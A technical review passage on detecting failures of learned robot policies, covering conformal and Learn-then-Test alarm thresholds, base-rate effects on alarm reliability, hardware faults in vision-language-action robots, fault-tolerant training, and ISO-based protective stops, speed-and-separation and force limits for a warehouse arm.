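Monitors can lose most of their accuracy when the task changes, and good results on familiar tasks do not show which ones will. In the early-detection test, a monitor using a distance like VLA-FAIL's, but measured to both successes and failures, scored 71.2 on the familiar tasks of the new-skills split, ahead of VLA-TuG's 67.8. On the new skills, its score fell to 15.9, below the ceiling for unrelated alarms. ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 68% on three unseen LIBERO-10 tasks, only slightly above SAFE-MLP's 65%, even though Liu and colleagues set the thresholds using successful rollouts of those tasks.

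Retraining a policy can change what each of its activations means, so a monitor that reads them may have to be retrained too. In SimplerEnv, SAFE needed a separate monitor for each of two robots because the two copies of the policy had different internal features. Training takes less than a minute for SAFE and about 7 seconds for VLA-TuG, but the developer first has to collect new successes and failures from the updated policy. ReAP's detector uses only camera images, so it would still run after an update, though the new policy might fail in ways that the detector's training data does not include.

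There is no good evidence yet that a monitor trained on one robot works on another. SAFE describes transfer between robots, and from simulation to a real robot, as unclear. For their real-robot tests, all of these teams fitted their monitors to data from the robot being tested.

Collecting failures is practical when a policy often drops things, but dangerous failures may be much rarer. If the warehouse policy makes one dangerous motion in 1,000 handovers, as in the earlier example, collecting 30 such motions at 20 handovers an hour would take about 1,500 hours.

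## Alarm thresholds and what an alarm is worth

Developers of a policy monitor must choose the score at which it raises an alarm. Many use conformal prediction, which sets this threshold from past runs so that the false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs with an alarm) stays below a chosen limit. But whether a worker should believe an alarm also depends on how often the robot fails.

### A threshold from 19 successful rollouts

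Suppose the warehouse team records 19 successful handovers and writes down the highest score the monitor gave in each. In order, these illustrative scores are 0.21, 0.24, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.31, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36, 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.43, 0.46, 0.49, 0.52, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.74. For $n$ rollouts and a false-alarm limit $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

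The brackets mean rounding up. With a limit of 10%, $k$ is 18 and the threshold is 0.61.

If the next successful handover resembles the earlier ones, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places: below all 19 earlier scores, between two neighbouring scores, or above them all. Only the top two places are above 0.61, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20, or 10%. This reasoning holds however the monitor computes the score.

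A team with few successful rollouts can't guarantee a low limit. A 10% limit needs at least 9 successful rollouts and a 1% limit needs at least 99, because with fewer the formula requires a score beyond the largest one recorded. Römer and colleagues averaged FIPER's results over limits from 10% down to 1%, but by this formula the 10 rollouts they had for each real task are too few for any limit below about 9.1%.

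The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 19 handovers the team might have recorded. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the distribution of the true rate for a single set. With 19 handovers, the true rate is between about 2% and 23% for nine sets out of ten, and above 10% for 42% of sets. The paper suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, which would typically keep the true rate between 8% and 12%.

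### Thresholds that change during a task

A constant threshold that tolerates a tricky grasp may be too lenient while the arm is simply carrying a box, so SAFE and FIPER can use one that varies with time:

$$\gamma_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful rollouts at time $t$, and $w_t$ is their typical spread. In the standard construction, the team computes both from some of its successful rollouts. For each remaining successful rollout, it finds the largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/w_t$, where $s_t$ is the score, then sets $q$ to the $k$-th smallest of these values. Suppose that during carrying the average is 0.2 and the spread is 0.05, and that during grasping they are 0.5 and 0.1. If $q$ is 2, the thresholds are 0.3 for carrying and 0.7 for grasping, so a score of 0.5 triggers an alarm during carrying but not during grasping. The false-alarm limit applies to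 a rollout as a whole because each rollout contributes one value.

Taking a separate quantile of the scores at each time step is simpler but gives up the guarantee, because the small chances of a false alarm at each step add up over the rollout. FIPER's best overall results came from this method, with false alarms in 35% of successful rollouts.

The two threshold types with a guarantee did better but still exceeded their false-alarm limits of 1 to 10%. The time-varying band gave false alarms in 16% of successful rollouts and the constant threshold in 13%. One likely reason is that the tests included altered scenes. Römer and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train the novelty score and set the thresholds, which the proof does not strictly allow.

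A time-varying threshold can be wrong for the robot's current step if something slows the robot down. If a heavy box delays the grasp by two seconds, the monitor may apply the stricter threshold meant for carrying while the robot is still grasping. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason.

### When new rollouts differ from the old

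The guarantee requires the old rollouts and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. This holds if all are drawn independently from the same conditions. It fails if the team calibrates the monitor in summer, when workers have bare hands, and uses it in winter, when they wear gloves.

Successive moments of one rollout are never exchangeable, because each follows from the last. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* by using one summary score per rollout, as in the example of the 19 handovers. They warn that changed surroundings, different operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift can still invalidate the threshold.

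New tasks can also push the false-alarm rate above its limit. *SAFE* set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on unseen ones, and the rate exceeded the limit on three of five benchmarks.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tries to anticipate such changes. The team adds distracting objects to the scene or rewords the instruction, runs the policy again, and includes the new rollouts when training and calibrating SAFE. On a real arm running π0, this raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54, while changing only the calibration data raised it to 0.45. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. The team does not claim that the altered rollouts are exchangeable with those in later use, so the formal guarantee is lost. The method also helps only with changes that somebody thought to include.

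Even when exchangeability holds, the limit applies only on average across rollouts. If workers wear brown gloves in 2% of successful handovers, the monitor could raise an alarm in all of those and still stay within a 10% limit overall. Angelopoulos and Bates describe how to fix this by calibrating each group separately, but the team would need about 950 successful handovers to collect 19 with brown gloves.

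Calibrating an alarm threshold to limit false alarms does not limit missed failures. After calibration, a monitor that produced random numbers would meet a 10% false-alarm limit but detect only about 10% of failures.

### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for keeping several error rates within set limits at once. The method initially assumes that each candidate threshold breaks at least one of the limits, and accepts a threshold only if the calibration data provide strong evidence against that assumption.

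Podolinsky and colleagues use this method to calibrate VLA-TuG to a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early detection rate. Suppose the false-alarm rate must be at most 20% and the early detection rate at least 35%, and the calibration set holds 80 successes and 100 failures. One candidate threshold gives 6 false alarms and 55 early detections. If the true false-alarm rate were 20%, the chance of 6 or fewer false alarms in 80 successes would be 0.0018. If the true early detection rate were 35%, the chance of 55 or more early detections in 100 failures would be below 0.0001. The method uses the larger of the two probabilities, 0.0018.

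How small this probability must be depends on how many thresholds the method tries. Podolinsky and colleagues allow a 10% chance that at least one accepted threshold misses a target. Their search starts from 40 points on a grid of 181 thresholds and moves upward from each until a test fails, so the probability in each test must be at most 0.1/40, or 0.0025. The example passes, but with 8 false alarms in 80 the probability would be 0.013 and the threshold would fail, even though that is half the permitted rate.

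If several thresholds pass, the program picks the one with the most early detections in the calibration data. If none passes, it returns no threshold, and the developers learn before deployment that they cannot support their targets. The method needs many failed rollouts with labelled failure times, and enough successful rollouts. On their real robot, Podolinsky and colleagues had only 12 to 14 successes per run for calibration. Even with no false alarms, 14 successes could not support a limit on the false-alarm rate below about 35%.

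### Fourteen test runs

Podolinsky and colleagues compared Learn-then-Test with a standard conformal threshold in 14 runs on simulated tasks. The table shows how often each target held on unseen tasks. The Learn-then-Test percentages cover only the runs in which that method returned a threshold, while the conformal percentages cover all 14 runs.

| False-alarm limit | Early detection target | Runs with no threshold | False-alarm limit held, Learn-then-Test | Early detection target held, Learn-then-Test | False-alarm limit held, conformal |
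|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None possible | 14 | – | – | 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 | 86% | 71% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 | 71% | 57% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 6 | 75% | 75% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 | 86% | 57% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 4 | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 4 | 40% | 90% | 0% |

At false-alarm limits of 15% and above, Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 runs. It kept false alarms within the limit in 40 to 86% of the remaining runs, compared with at most 21% for the conformal threshold. The number of runs without a threshold reflects how the team chose the early detection targets. For each false-alarm limit, they reported the highest target for which Learn-then-Test returned a threshold in at least half of the runs. No target met this criterion at a limit of 10%.

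Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage on unseen tasks comes from the wide margin it leaves below the false-alarm limit, which offsets some of the change between tasks. With a 20% limit, it produced false alarms in 15.5% of successful rollouts on unseen tasks and detected 37% of failures early. The conformal method with a 10% limit produced almost the same results, 15.6% and 35%. A developer could therefore get similar performance by setting a stricter limit for the conformal method, but would not know in advance how strict to make it.

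On familiar tasks, both Learn-then-Test targets held in every run that had a threshold, while the conformal limit held in 57 to 71% of runs. This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which applies only to the average. For example, with a 20% limit, the average false-alarm rate on these tasks was 19.2%. The results for unseen tasks come from only ten different sets of tasks, because some of the 14 runs used the same set.

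### The probability that an alarm is true

Let $D$ be the share of failures the monitor detects, $f$ its false-alarm rate and $p$ the share of rollouts that fail. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)f}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 rollouts with a monitor that detects 80% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

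| Rollouts that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Probability that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

The monitor is equally good in all three rows, but a more reliable robot has fewer failures to detect and more successes that can trigger false alarms. Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about programs that detect intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most such programs based on machine learning still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100.

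If the warehouse policy makes one dangerous motion in 1,000 handovers, as in the earlier example, the last row applies. At 20 handovers an hour, the worker would get about two false alarms an hour and one true alarm every 62 hours. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.08%. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 1,249 successful rollouts.

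An alarm that is right 0.8% of the time can still be useful if the response causes little disruption. If the arm pauses for 10 seconds at each alarm, false alarms stop it for 20 seconds an hour, and most owners would accept about 125 pauses to prevent one crushed hand. Asking the worker to judge each alarm would be a mistake. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) notes that frequent false alarms reduce operators' trust in a robot. The usual remedy is to show only alarms that persist, but this can hide a true alarm that occurs only once, as may well happen when a gripper reaches for a hand.

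### Tests with many failures

Researchers need failures to measure a detection rate, so they choose tasks on which the policy often fails. Half of the real rollouts in SAFE were failures, and SAFE left out a simulated task on which the policy succeeded 98% of the time. This is a sensible way to measure $D$ and $f$, but any figure that depends on the mix of successes and failures will overstate how well the alarm would work on a reliable robot.

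Podolinsky and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability that an alarm is true. With a 20% false-alarm limit and a 35% early detection target, the bound is 71%, but it is that high because about 58% of their calibration rollouts were failures. For a robot that fails once in 100 rollouts, the same limit and target would give a bound of only 1.7%.

F1 scores have the same problem. On the real arm running π0, SAFECAST scored 0.54, while a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the rollouts failed. The same monitor would score about 0.02 on a robot that fails once in 100 rollouts.

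Balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of rollouts that fail, but it ignores when the alarm comes. On FIPER's three simulated tasks, *EgoOddball* (2026) tested a simple timer that raises an alarm when a rollout has lasted longer than 95% of the successful calibration rollouts. The timer's balanced accuracy, calculated from the published rates, is 70% for sorting blocks, 98% for stacking them and 95% for pushing a T-shaped block, compared with FIPER's 66%, 73% and 71%. However, the timer can detect a failure only after the task should have been finished. FIPER detected 57%, 81% and 78% of failures before that point, which makes it more useful despite its lower accuracy.

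An accurate monitor that uses more than the time can also be late. In one simulated test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. On a real task with a stove, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, with a median alarm two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. Two seconds would be enough to stop the warehouse arm. However, the monitor raised a false alarm in one of only eight successful runs, so its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 50%.

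### Hardware alarms

The same arithmetic applies to hardware. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of this problem in programs that look for structural damage, which is also rare. For the fleet of 96 robots, the earlier estimate of about 50 false alarms for every real incident means that about 2% of alarms would be real.

A technician can improve on that with a second test, because most hardware faults are still there when the robot stops. Suppose the technician checks the suspect part with a separate instrument that detects 95% of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 1% of healthy parts. If the two tests' errors are independent, a part that fails both has about a 65% chance of being faulty. Engineers can't retest a policy this way, because pausing the arm changes the situation that caused the alarm. They can only replay the recording.

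Conformal prediction also applies to the usual hardware threshold, the largest healthy residual plus a margin. With 99 recorded motions, a threshold set at the largest residual, without a margin, would limit false alarms to 1% of new motions if they resemble the recorded ones. At one motion per handover and 20 handovers an hour, that could still mean a false alarm every five hours, so the margin is necessary. But engineers usually choose the margin by judgement, and they can't use the conformal bound to work out how many false alarms it will prevent.

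| | Hardware warning | Policy warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for normal behaviour | Equations of motion, or recordings of the healthy robot | Successful rollouts of the same policy |
| Data on failures | Mostly faults that researchers introduced; few natural ones | None for some monitors; for others, failed rollouts, which rarely include harm to people |
| Lead time | Often weeks for gradual wear; for a sudden fault, the alarm comes milliseconds or more after it starts | From a few seconds before the failure to well after it |
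| Basis of the threshold | Largest healthy residual plus a margin, or a chosen wear limit | Quantile of scores from successful rollouts, or Learn-then-Test with failed ones as well |
| What invalidates it | Wrong payload, changed friction or temperature, new motions outside the recorded range | New objects, tasks or surroundings, a retrained policy, worn parts or drifting sensors |

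## Hardware faults in robots run by learned policies

A learned policy reads the robot's sensors and acts through its motors, so a defect in either can make the policy fail. In *From bits to atoms*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide a robot into four layers: the physical parts, the operating and communication software, the decision-making algorithms, and the remote computers that store data and send out updates. They argue that a failure rarely stays in the layer where it began.

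The warehouse robot's drifting shoulder encoder is a fault in the physical layer. The communication software passes the wrong angles to the policy, which learned from correct ones. If the owner later sends this robot's recordings to the developer for retraining, the wrong angles also enter the training data for every other robot's next update.

### Faults as unfamiliar situations

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine VLAs on the simulated LIBERO tasks, altering only the robot and its setup. It applied eleven kinds of change, each at five severities. The eight models that attempted all the tasks had an average success rate of 93.2% on the normal robot, 91.4% at the mildest severity, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the worst.

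The table gives percentage success rates for four of the models, averaged over the five severities. OFT-Plus is OpenVLA-OFT with further training on altered scenes and camera views.

| Change to the robot | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.6 |
| Main camera moved | 74.2 | 59.0 | 78.7 | 29.5 |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 67.4 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 82.3 |
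| Commands rotated by a calibration error | 75.1 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 96.8 |
| Commands executed too strongly or too weakly | 93.2 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| Noise in the hand position sent to the policy | 96.8 | 96.4 | 96.8 | 92.7 |
| Gripper pads worn or oversized | 88.9 | 87.2 | 87.4 | 87.0 |

Noise in the reported hand position made almost no difference to three of these models, probably because they locate the arm with the cameras. But a faulty encoder also affects the joint controller. When Cui and colleagues added 2 cm of noise to the controller's own readings, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96.0% to 47.0%.

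The calibration error rotates every command by 2 to 25 degrees about a vertical axis, much as an offset in the base joint's encoder would. X-VLA lost less than a point, perhaps because it outputs absolute positions and the controller keeps correcting until the arm arrives. This correction would not help with a real encoder offset, because the controller would measure the remaining error with the faulty encoder.

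Random errors in the commands can do more harm than consistent ones. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that noise of 2.5% of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4%, and noise of 5% made it fail completely. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, π0 still succeeded 88.1% of the time when commands were consistently 5 to 50% too strong or too weak. A policy can use the next image to correct an arm that stopped short, but it cannot predict an error that changes at every step.

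Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, locked one joint of a simulated Franka arm at a time. The average success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.6% to 48.4%. Success was 0% with the second joint locked, which mainly moves the arm up and down, and 86.9% with the sixth locked. A locked joint makes some tasks physically impossible, but extra friction also cut the average, to between 55% and 61%, even though the arm could still reach every position.

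In another test, the team locked a joint for part of the task and then released it. The longer the joint was locked, the less often the policy succeeded afterwards, even though the hardware was working normally again. By then the fault had moved the arm into positions unlike those in training, and the policy often failed to recover.

### Training on simulated faults

Developers can prepare a policy for such situations by simulating faults during training. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint $j$ a health value $h_j$ from 0 (dead) to 1 (fully working) and multiply the policy's command $a_j$ by it:

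$$a_j^{\text{executed}} = h_j\,a_j$$

A joint with a health of 0.6 produces 6 N·m when commanded to produce 10 N·m. The simulator varies the health values during training, and a small network learns to estimate them from the last ten observations and commands. The policy receives the estimate as an extra input, so it can learn to shift work to healthier joints.

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot, to keep walking after a motor loses power. Most of the benefit of giving the policy past observations came from adding just one, which shows whether a joint moved as commanded when compared with the current observation. *FT-WBC*, the controller for a legged robot with an arm, uses its fault estimate to stop the body from leaning toward a failed leg. Jo and colleagues left the vision-language-action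 (VLA) model unchanged and added a small network, J-PARC, that corrects the model's commands.

| Study | Robot | Fault | Without fault training | With fault training | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FT-WBC* | Unitree Go2 with an arm | Leg motor severely weakened | 37.5% stayed upright | 91.8% stayed upright | Simulation |
| *FT-WBC* | Unitree Go2 with an arm | Leg motor dead | 29.4% stayed upright | 80.8% stayed upright | Simulation |
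| *FT-WBC* | Unitree Go2 with an arm | Leg joint locked | Not tested | 50 of 60 stayed upright, 39 finished the task | Hardware |
| Gravina and colleagues | Kyon | Knee motor dead | Not tested | Walked on flat ground, no success rate given | Hardware |
| Zhang and colleagues | Franka arm stacking cubes | One to four joints weakened or dead | 12.2% succeeded | 27.4% succeeded | Simulation |
| Jo and colleagues | Franka arm with π0.5 | One joint locked | 48.4% succeeded | 55.2% succeeded | Simulation |
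| Jo and colleagues | WidowX arm with π0.5 | One joint locked | None succeeded | Most succeeded | Hardware |

The strongest results are for legged robots in simulation. The Go2's comparison controller is an older design that differs in more than its lack of fault training, so fault training may not explain the whole gap. Withholding the fault estimate from FT-WBC's leg policy reduced the share of robots that stayed upright to 67.7% with a weakened motor and 52.5% with a dead one. The locked-joint trials are a good test of an unfamiliar fault because training included only weakened and dead motors.

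Training the stacking arm on faults without the health estimate gave a success rate of 11.1%, no better than ordinary training. But knowing which joint has failed is not always enough. When Jo and colleagues supplied a standard geometric correction method with the correct identity of the locked joint, average success was 46.8%, slightly below the uncorrected policy's. The method moved the hand toward each target separately, so small errors still built up and took the arm away from familiar paths. The trials on the real WidowX arm covered only two joints and one task, moving a bowl.

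A simulated fault can also differ from the real one. Zhang and colleagues simulated weak motors in walking robots by reducing how far each joint's target moved from its default angle. In a real robot with a weak motor, the joint controller would still receive the full target and increase the current to reach it.

### Faults that the policy hides

This compensation can conceal a worsening fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the warehouse arm's shoulder motor can deliver 90 N·m when new, and holding a 2 kg box at full stretch takes 70 N·m. If the motor loses 20% of its torque, the controller commands 87.5 N·m and the arm moves as before. At a loss of 22%, the motor can only just hold the box, and a slightly heavier one makes the arm sag. Deliveries would look normal until then. The momentum observer, with its 4 N·m threshold, would raise an alarm at a loss of about 5% if it had the correct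 weight for the box.

A learned policy can hide a hardware fault by compensating for it. For example, if encoder drift makes the gripper overshoot by 7 cm and the policy moves it back, a worker waiting for a box gets it a moment later and the log records a success.

Noticing such faults from success rates alone is slow. With the sixth joint completely locked, π0.5 still succeeded in 86.9% of the simulated tasks. At that rate, an owner watching 20 attempts would have about a 50% chance of seeing two or fewer failures.

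A fault's effects can also appear in a later task. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten policies on simulated chains of five instructions and changed a condition, such as the camera's position or the lighting, during one instruction. Even when a policy completed that instruction both with and without the change, it was 5.0 to 16.8 percentage points less likely to complete the next one with the change in place. Only some of the changes resemble hardware faults, but the result is a reason to check later tasks as well as the one in which a fault begins.

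*Fault-Tolerant, Rigidity-Preserving Control of Inflatable Truss Robots* (2026) shows that feedback can hide a fault. A robot with feedback and one drive roller working at 66% followed its path with 7.1% less error than the same robot with no fault and no feedback.

The best evidence of the danger comes from drones. In *Early warning signals for loss of control* (2025), van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues cut pieces off a drone's propeller blades and made 247 flights with 0%, 10% or 15% damage. The drone flew almost exactly as it had undamaged when the damage was 10%, but at 15% it sometimes lost control in demanding conditions.

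The team found an earlier sign in the rotor speeds. A system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so each reading resembles the previous one more closely. They measured this similarity repeatedly during each flight. A measurement from a drone with 10% damage was higher than one from an undamaged drone 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, the figure was 76%. A single measurement is therefore weak evidence, and the method does not identify the cause or show how close the drone is to losing control.

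These drones and the truss robot used conventional controllers. No published study appears to have followed a learned policy on a physical robot while a part gradually wore out, so nobody knows how much warning its task performance would give. Training on simulated faults may reduce that warning by keeping the success rate high for longer. But it also produces a health estimate, which a maintenance program could record. An owner could then order a replacement motor when the estimate falls below, for example, 0.8, even if every delivery still succeeds.

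### Retraining when a part needs replacing

Suppose the drifting encoder makes the warehouse policy miss boxes, and the policy monitor raises an alarm. The developer assumes the policy is at fault, records new demonstrations on the same robot and retrains the policy. It learns to aim 4 degrees lower, and the success rate recovers. When a technician later replaces the encoder, the gripper stops 7 cm short. If the developer has sent the update to the whole fleet, the healthy robots start missing boxes when they receive it.

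Retraining a policy to handle the wrong cause of failure may also not help. OFT-Plus did much better than OpenVLA-OFT when the main camera moved, but its success rate with miscalibrated commands was one percentage point lower. Jo and colleagues also tested a version of π0.5 trained to withstand noise in its images and commands. With a locked joint, it succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the ordinary version.

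*Physical AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends recording both the command the policy requested and the command the robot applied, because a speed limit or safety filter may have changed it. Without both records, a later failure can be wrongly blamed on the policy. Detecting a weak motor also requires logging the measured motion and motor current, since the motor may receive the right command and still not carry it out.

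Detecting a failure and diagnosing it are separate problems. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) notes that a misunderstood instruction and a disturbance from contact can trigger the same alarm but need different responses. After an attempt has ended, *ProTracer* (2026) uses joint data to estimate what type of failure occurred and when it began. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* explains failures using the policy's internal features. Such a method might show that the policy's estimate of the arm's position is wrong without showing that a faulty encoder caused the error. According to *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), several existing diagnosis systems were trained on failures whose cause is visible in the scene, but a worn gear usually isn't visible.

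### Combining the two alarms

An owner could compare the hardware residual from the momentum observer with the policy monitor's score. The table applies this to the warehouse arm.

| Hardware residual | Policy monitor | Likely cause | Check | Cases it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Nothing is wrong | Regular calibration against a fixed marker | A confident mistake, such as reaching for a glove |
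| High | Low | Weak motor or extra friction that the policy compensates for | Fixed test motion with an empty gripper and nobody nearby | A fault that comes and goes, or a worker's pull on the box |
| Low | High | Unfamiliar scene, or a camera or encoder fault | Same task and same policy version on a second robot | Failures too rare to repeat |
| High | High | Collision, or a fault that disturbs the arm's motion | Stop, clear the space around the arm, then run the test motion | A loose connector that caused a collision and then worked again, or a gear that the collision damaged |

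Encoder drift can appear in the first or third row because the momentum observer cannot detect it in any posture. If the policy corrects for the drift and the policy's monitor raises no alarm, only the calibration check will detect it. A dirty lens does not affect the torque residual either, so a low residual does not rule out a hardware fault.

When both alarms sound, the cause is much more likely to be a collision than a sudden drive fault. In the earlier examples, the drive fails dangerously about once in 100,000 hours, while the policy would strike a worker about once in 50 hours if nothing else stopped the arm. If every such event set off both alarms, collisions would do so 2,000 times for each time a drive fault did. The order of the alarms can help distinguish the two causes, since a policy mistake may raise the monitor's score before contact, but many monitors respond late.

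The second-robot check needs more attempts than an owner might expect. If the healthy robot succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts and the suspect one in 14, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Lighting and wear can also change during the test. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes comparing policies on one robot by running them in random order from each starting position, without telling the operator which policy is running. The random order spreads changes in lighting and wear about equally over the policies. An owner could switch between two robots in random order too, though it would be harder to hide which robot is running.

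No published study appears to have tested this kind of joint diagnosis, so its accuracy is unknown. An exact diagnosis may not always be necessary. *Which Hand Was Late?* describes tests on a simulated lock that needs two hands, with a known error introduced in each attempt. A simple strategy checked only whether the hands' actions had overlapped, applied the matching correction and, if that failed, applied both available corrections. Within two attempts, it repaired as many failures as a strategy that was given the true cause. In the warehouse, a wrong first guess does little harm if the first step is a short test motion, but retraining the policy on that guess could spread the error to the whole fleet.

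## Protective stops and other safety functions around a learned policy

The owner of the warehouse robot may need weeks to find out whether a worn part or the policy is causing trouble, and the worker needs protection in the meantime. Machine safety engineers conventionally treat the policy as untrusted. They assume it may command any motion the arm can make, and they use a simpler mechanism to prevent harm. That mechanism performs a safety function, which the European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines as a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk.

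### Leaving the policy out of the calculation

Suppose a protective stop covers every motion that could injure someone and fails dangerously once in 10 million hours on average. If the owner repairs the stop after any injury, each injury requires a new failure of the stop, so injuries average at most one per 10 million hours. This limit would hold even if the policy steered toward the worker's hand in every handover, so it can be calculated without the policy's own failure rate, which depends on the season and changes with every update.

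Engineers can calculate the failure rate of the protective stop from bench tests of its parts, and the logic connecting those parts is short enough for a reviewer to check line by line. The developer can release a new policy without collecting new evidence about the stop.

The argument holds only if the stop covers every dangerous motion. The emergency braking on the simulated car described earlier did not cover them all, and neither does the warehouse scanner, whose stopping zone is smaller than the arm's reach.

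### Speed and separation

A protective stop brings the robot to rest when a sensor detects a person or an exceeded limit, without anyone pressing a button. Under the EU regulation, the red emergency-stop button is only a backup to such measures. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the third edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-1, covers protective stops and two ways of sharing a space with people: speed-and-separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. It includes material on both from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, with its tools, boxes and surroundings, can be validated as collaborative.

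Speed-and-separation monitoring stops the robot before a person can reach it. With constant speeds, the formula in ISO/TS 15066 for the smallest permitted distance becomes

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

The person approaches at speed $v_h$ during the system's reaction time $T_r$ and the robot's stopping time $T_s$. The robot moves at $v_r$ until it starts to brake, then covers the braking distance $B$. $C$ allows for a body part that reaches past the point the sensor detects, and $Z$ for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

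The following values for the warehouse arm are illustrative. The walking speed is 1.6 m per second, the reaction time is 0.1 seconds and the stopping time is 0.2 seconds. The gripper moves at 0.5 m per second and brakes within 5 cm. $C$ is 85 cm because a scanner at ankle height detects feet but not outstretched hands, and $Z$ is 7 cm.

$$S = 0.48 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.85 + 0.07 = 1.50 \text{ m}$$

This is the distance between the worker and the gripper. With the base parked and the arm extended 1 m, the scanner would have to trigger the stop when someone's feet come within 2.5 m of the base instead of 0.8 m.

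Slowing the gripper to 0.1 m per second reduces $S$ only to about 1.16 m, because most of the distance is the allowance for an outstretched arm. A sensor that located hands directly would remove the need for that allowance, and $S$ would be 0.77 m even with hands moving at 2 m per second. But the sensor would have to recognise a hand in a brown glove, which the policy already has trouble doing.

A moving gripper therefore can't hand over a box under this rule. Instead, the arm could hold the box out while the worker is at a distance, then stop. The worker would take the box while a safety function checks that the arm stays still. The handover would take longer, but neither the drifting encoder nor the glove could then lead to the arm hitting the worker.

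### Force limits

If contact is unavoidable, engineers can limit how hard it is. ISO/TS 15066 allows up to 280 N for a brief blow to the hand and 140 N for sustained pressure. Its collision model treats the hand as a small mass behind a spring:

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}$$

The specification gives the hand a mass $m_h$ of 0.6 kg and a stiffness $k$ of 75,000 N per metre. If the moving arm and its box act like a mass $m_r$ of 8 kg, a gripper moving at 0.5 m per second hits a free hand with a force of about 100 N, well within the limit.

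The worker in the glove accident has a hand on the shelf, where it may be unable to move away. If it can't, the full 8 kg acts on it, and the force rises to about 390 N even without any push from the motors. Lowering the speed to 0.18 m per second would reduce the force to 140 N. The safe speed therefore depends on the furniture as well as the robot. Separate pressure limits also apply, because the corner of a box concentrates the force.

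### Run-time assurance and safety filters

A stop at a fixed distance interrupts a lot of harmless work. Run-time assurance lets the policy control the robot until a checker finds that its next command could make a safe stop impossible, and then hands control to a simple backup controller. For an arm approaching a forbidden zone at speed $v$, with a check every $\Delta t$ seconds and a braking deceleration $a$, the checker has to switch when the remaining distance $d$ falls to

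$$d = v\,\Delta t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the system checks the arm at each of the policy's 20 targets per second and the arm decelerates at 2.5 m/s², the warehouse arm must start braking 7.5 cm from the zone. The backup controller only has to stop the arm, so engineers can analyse it fully without knowing how the policy picks up boxes.

A backup can also keep the robot moving. In the self-driving Renault described by Conejo and colleagues, the supervisor can respond to a hazard by stopping the car immediately or by switching to a degraded mode, in which the car continues with slight adjustments. A degraded mode is useful on a busy road, but it requires more of the car's components to be working than braking does.

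A safety filter keeps the policy in control and changes its command as little as possible. At each step, it solves

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

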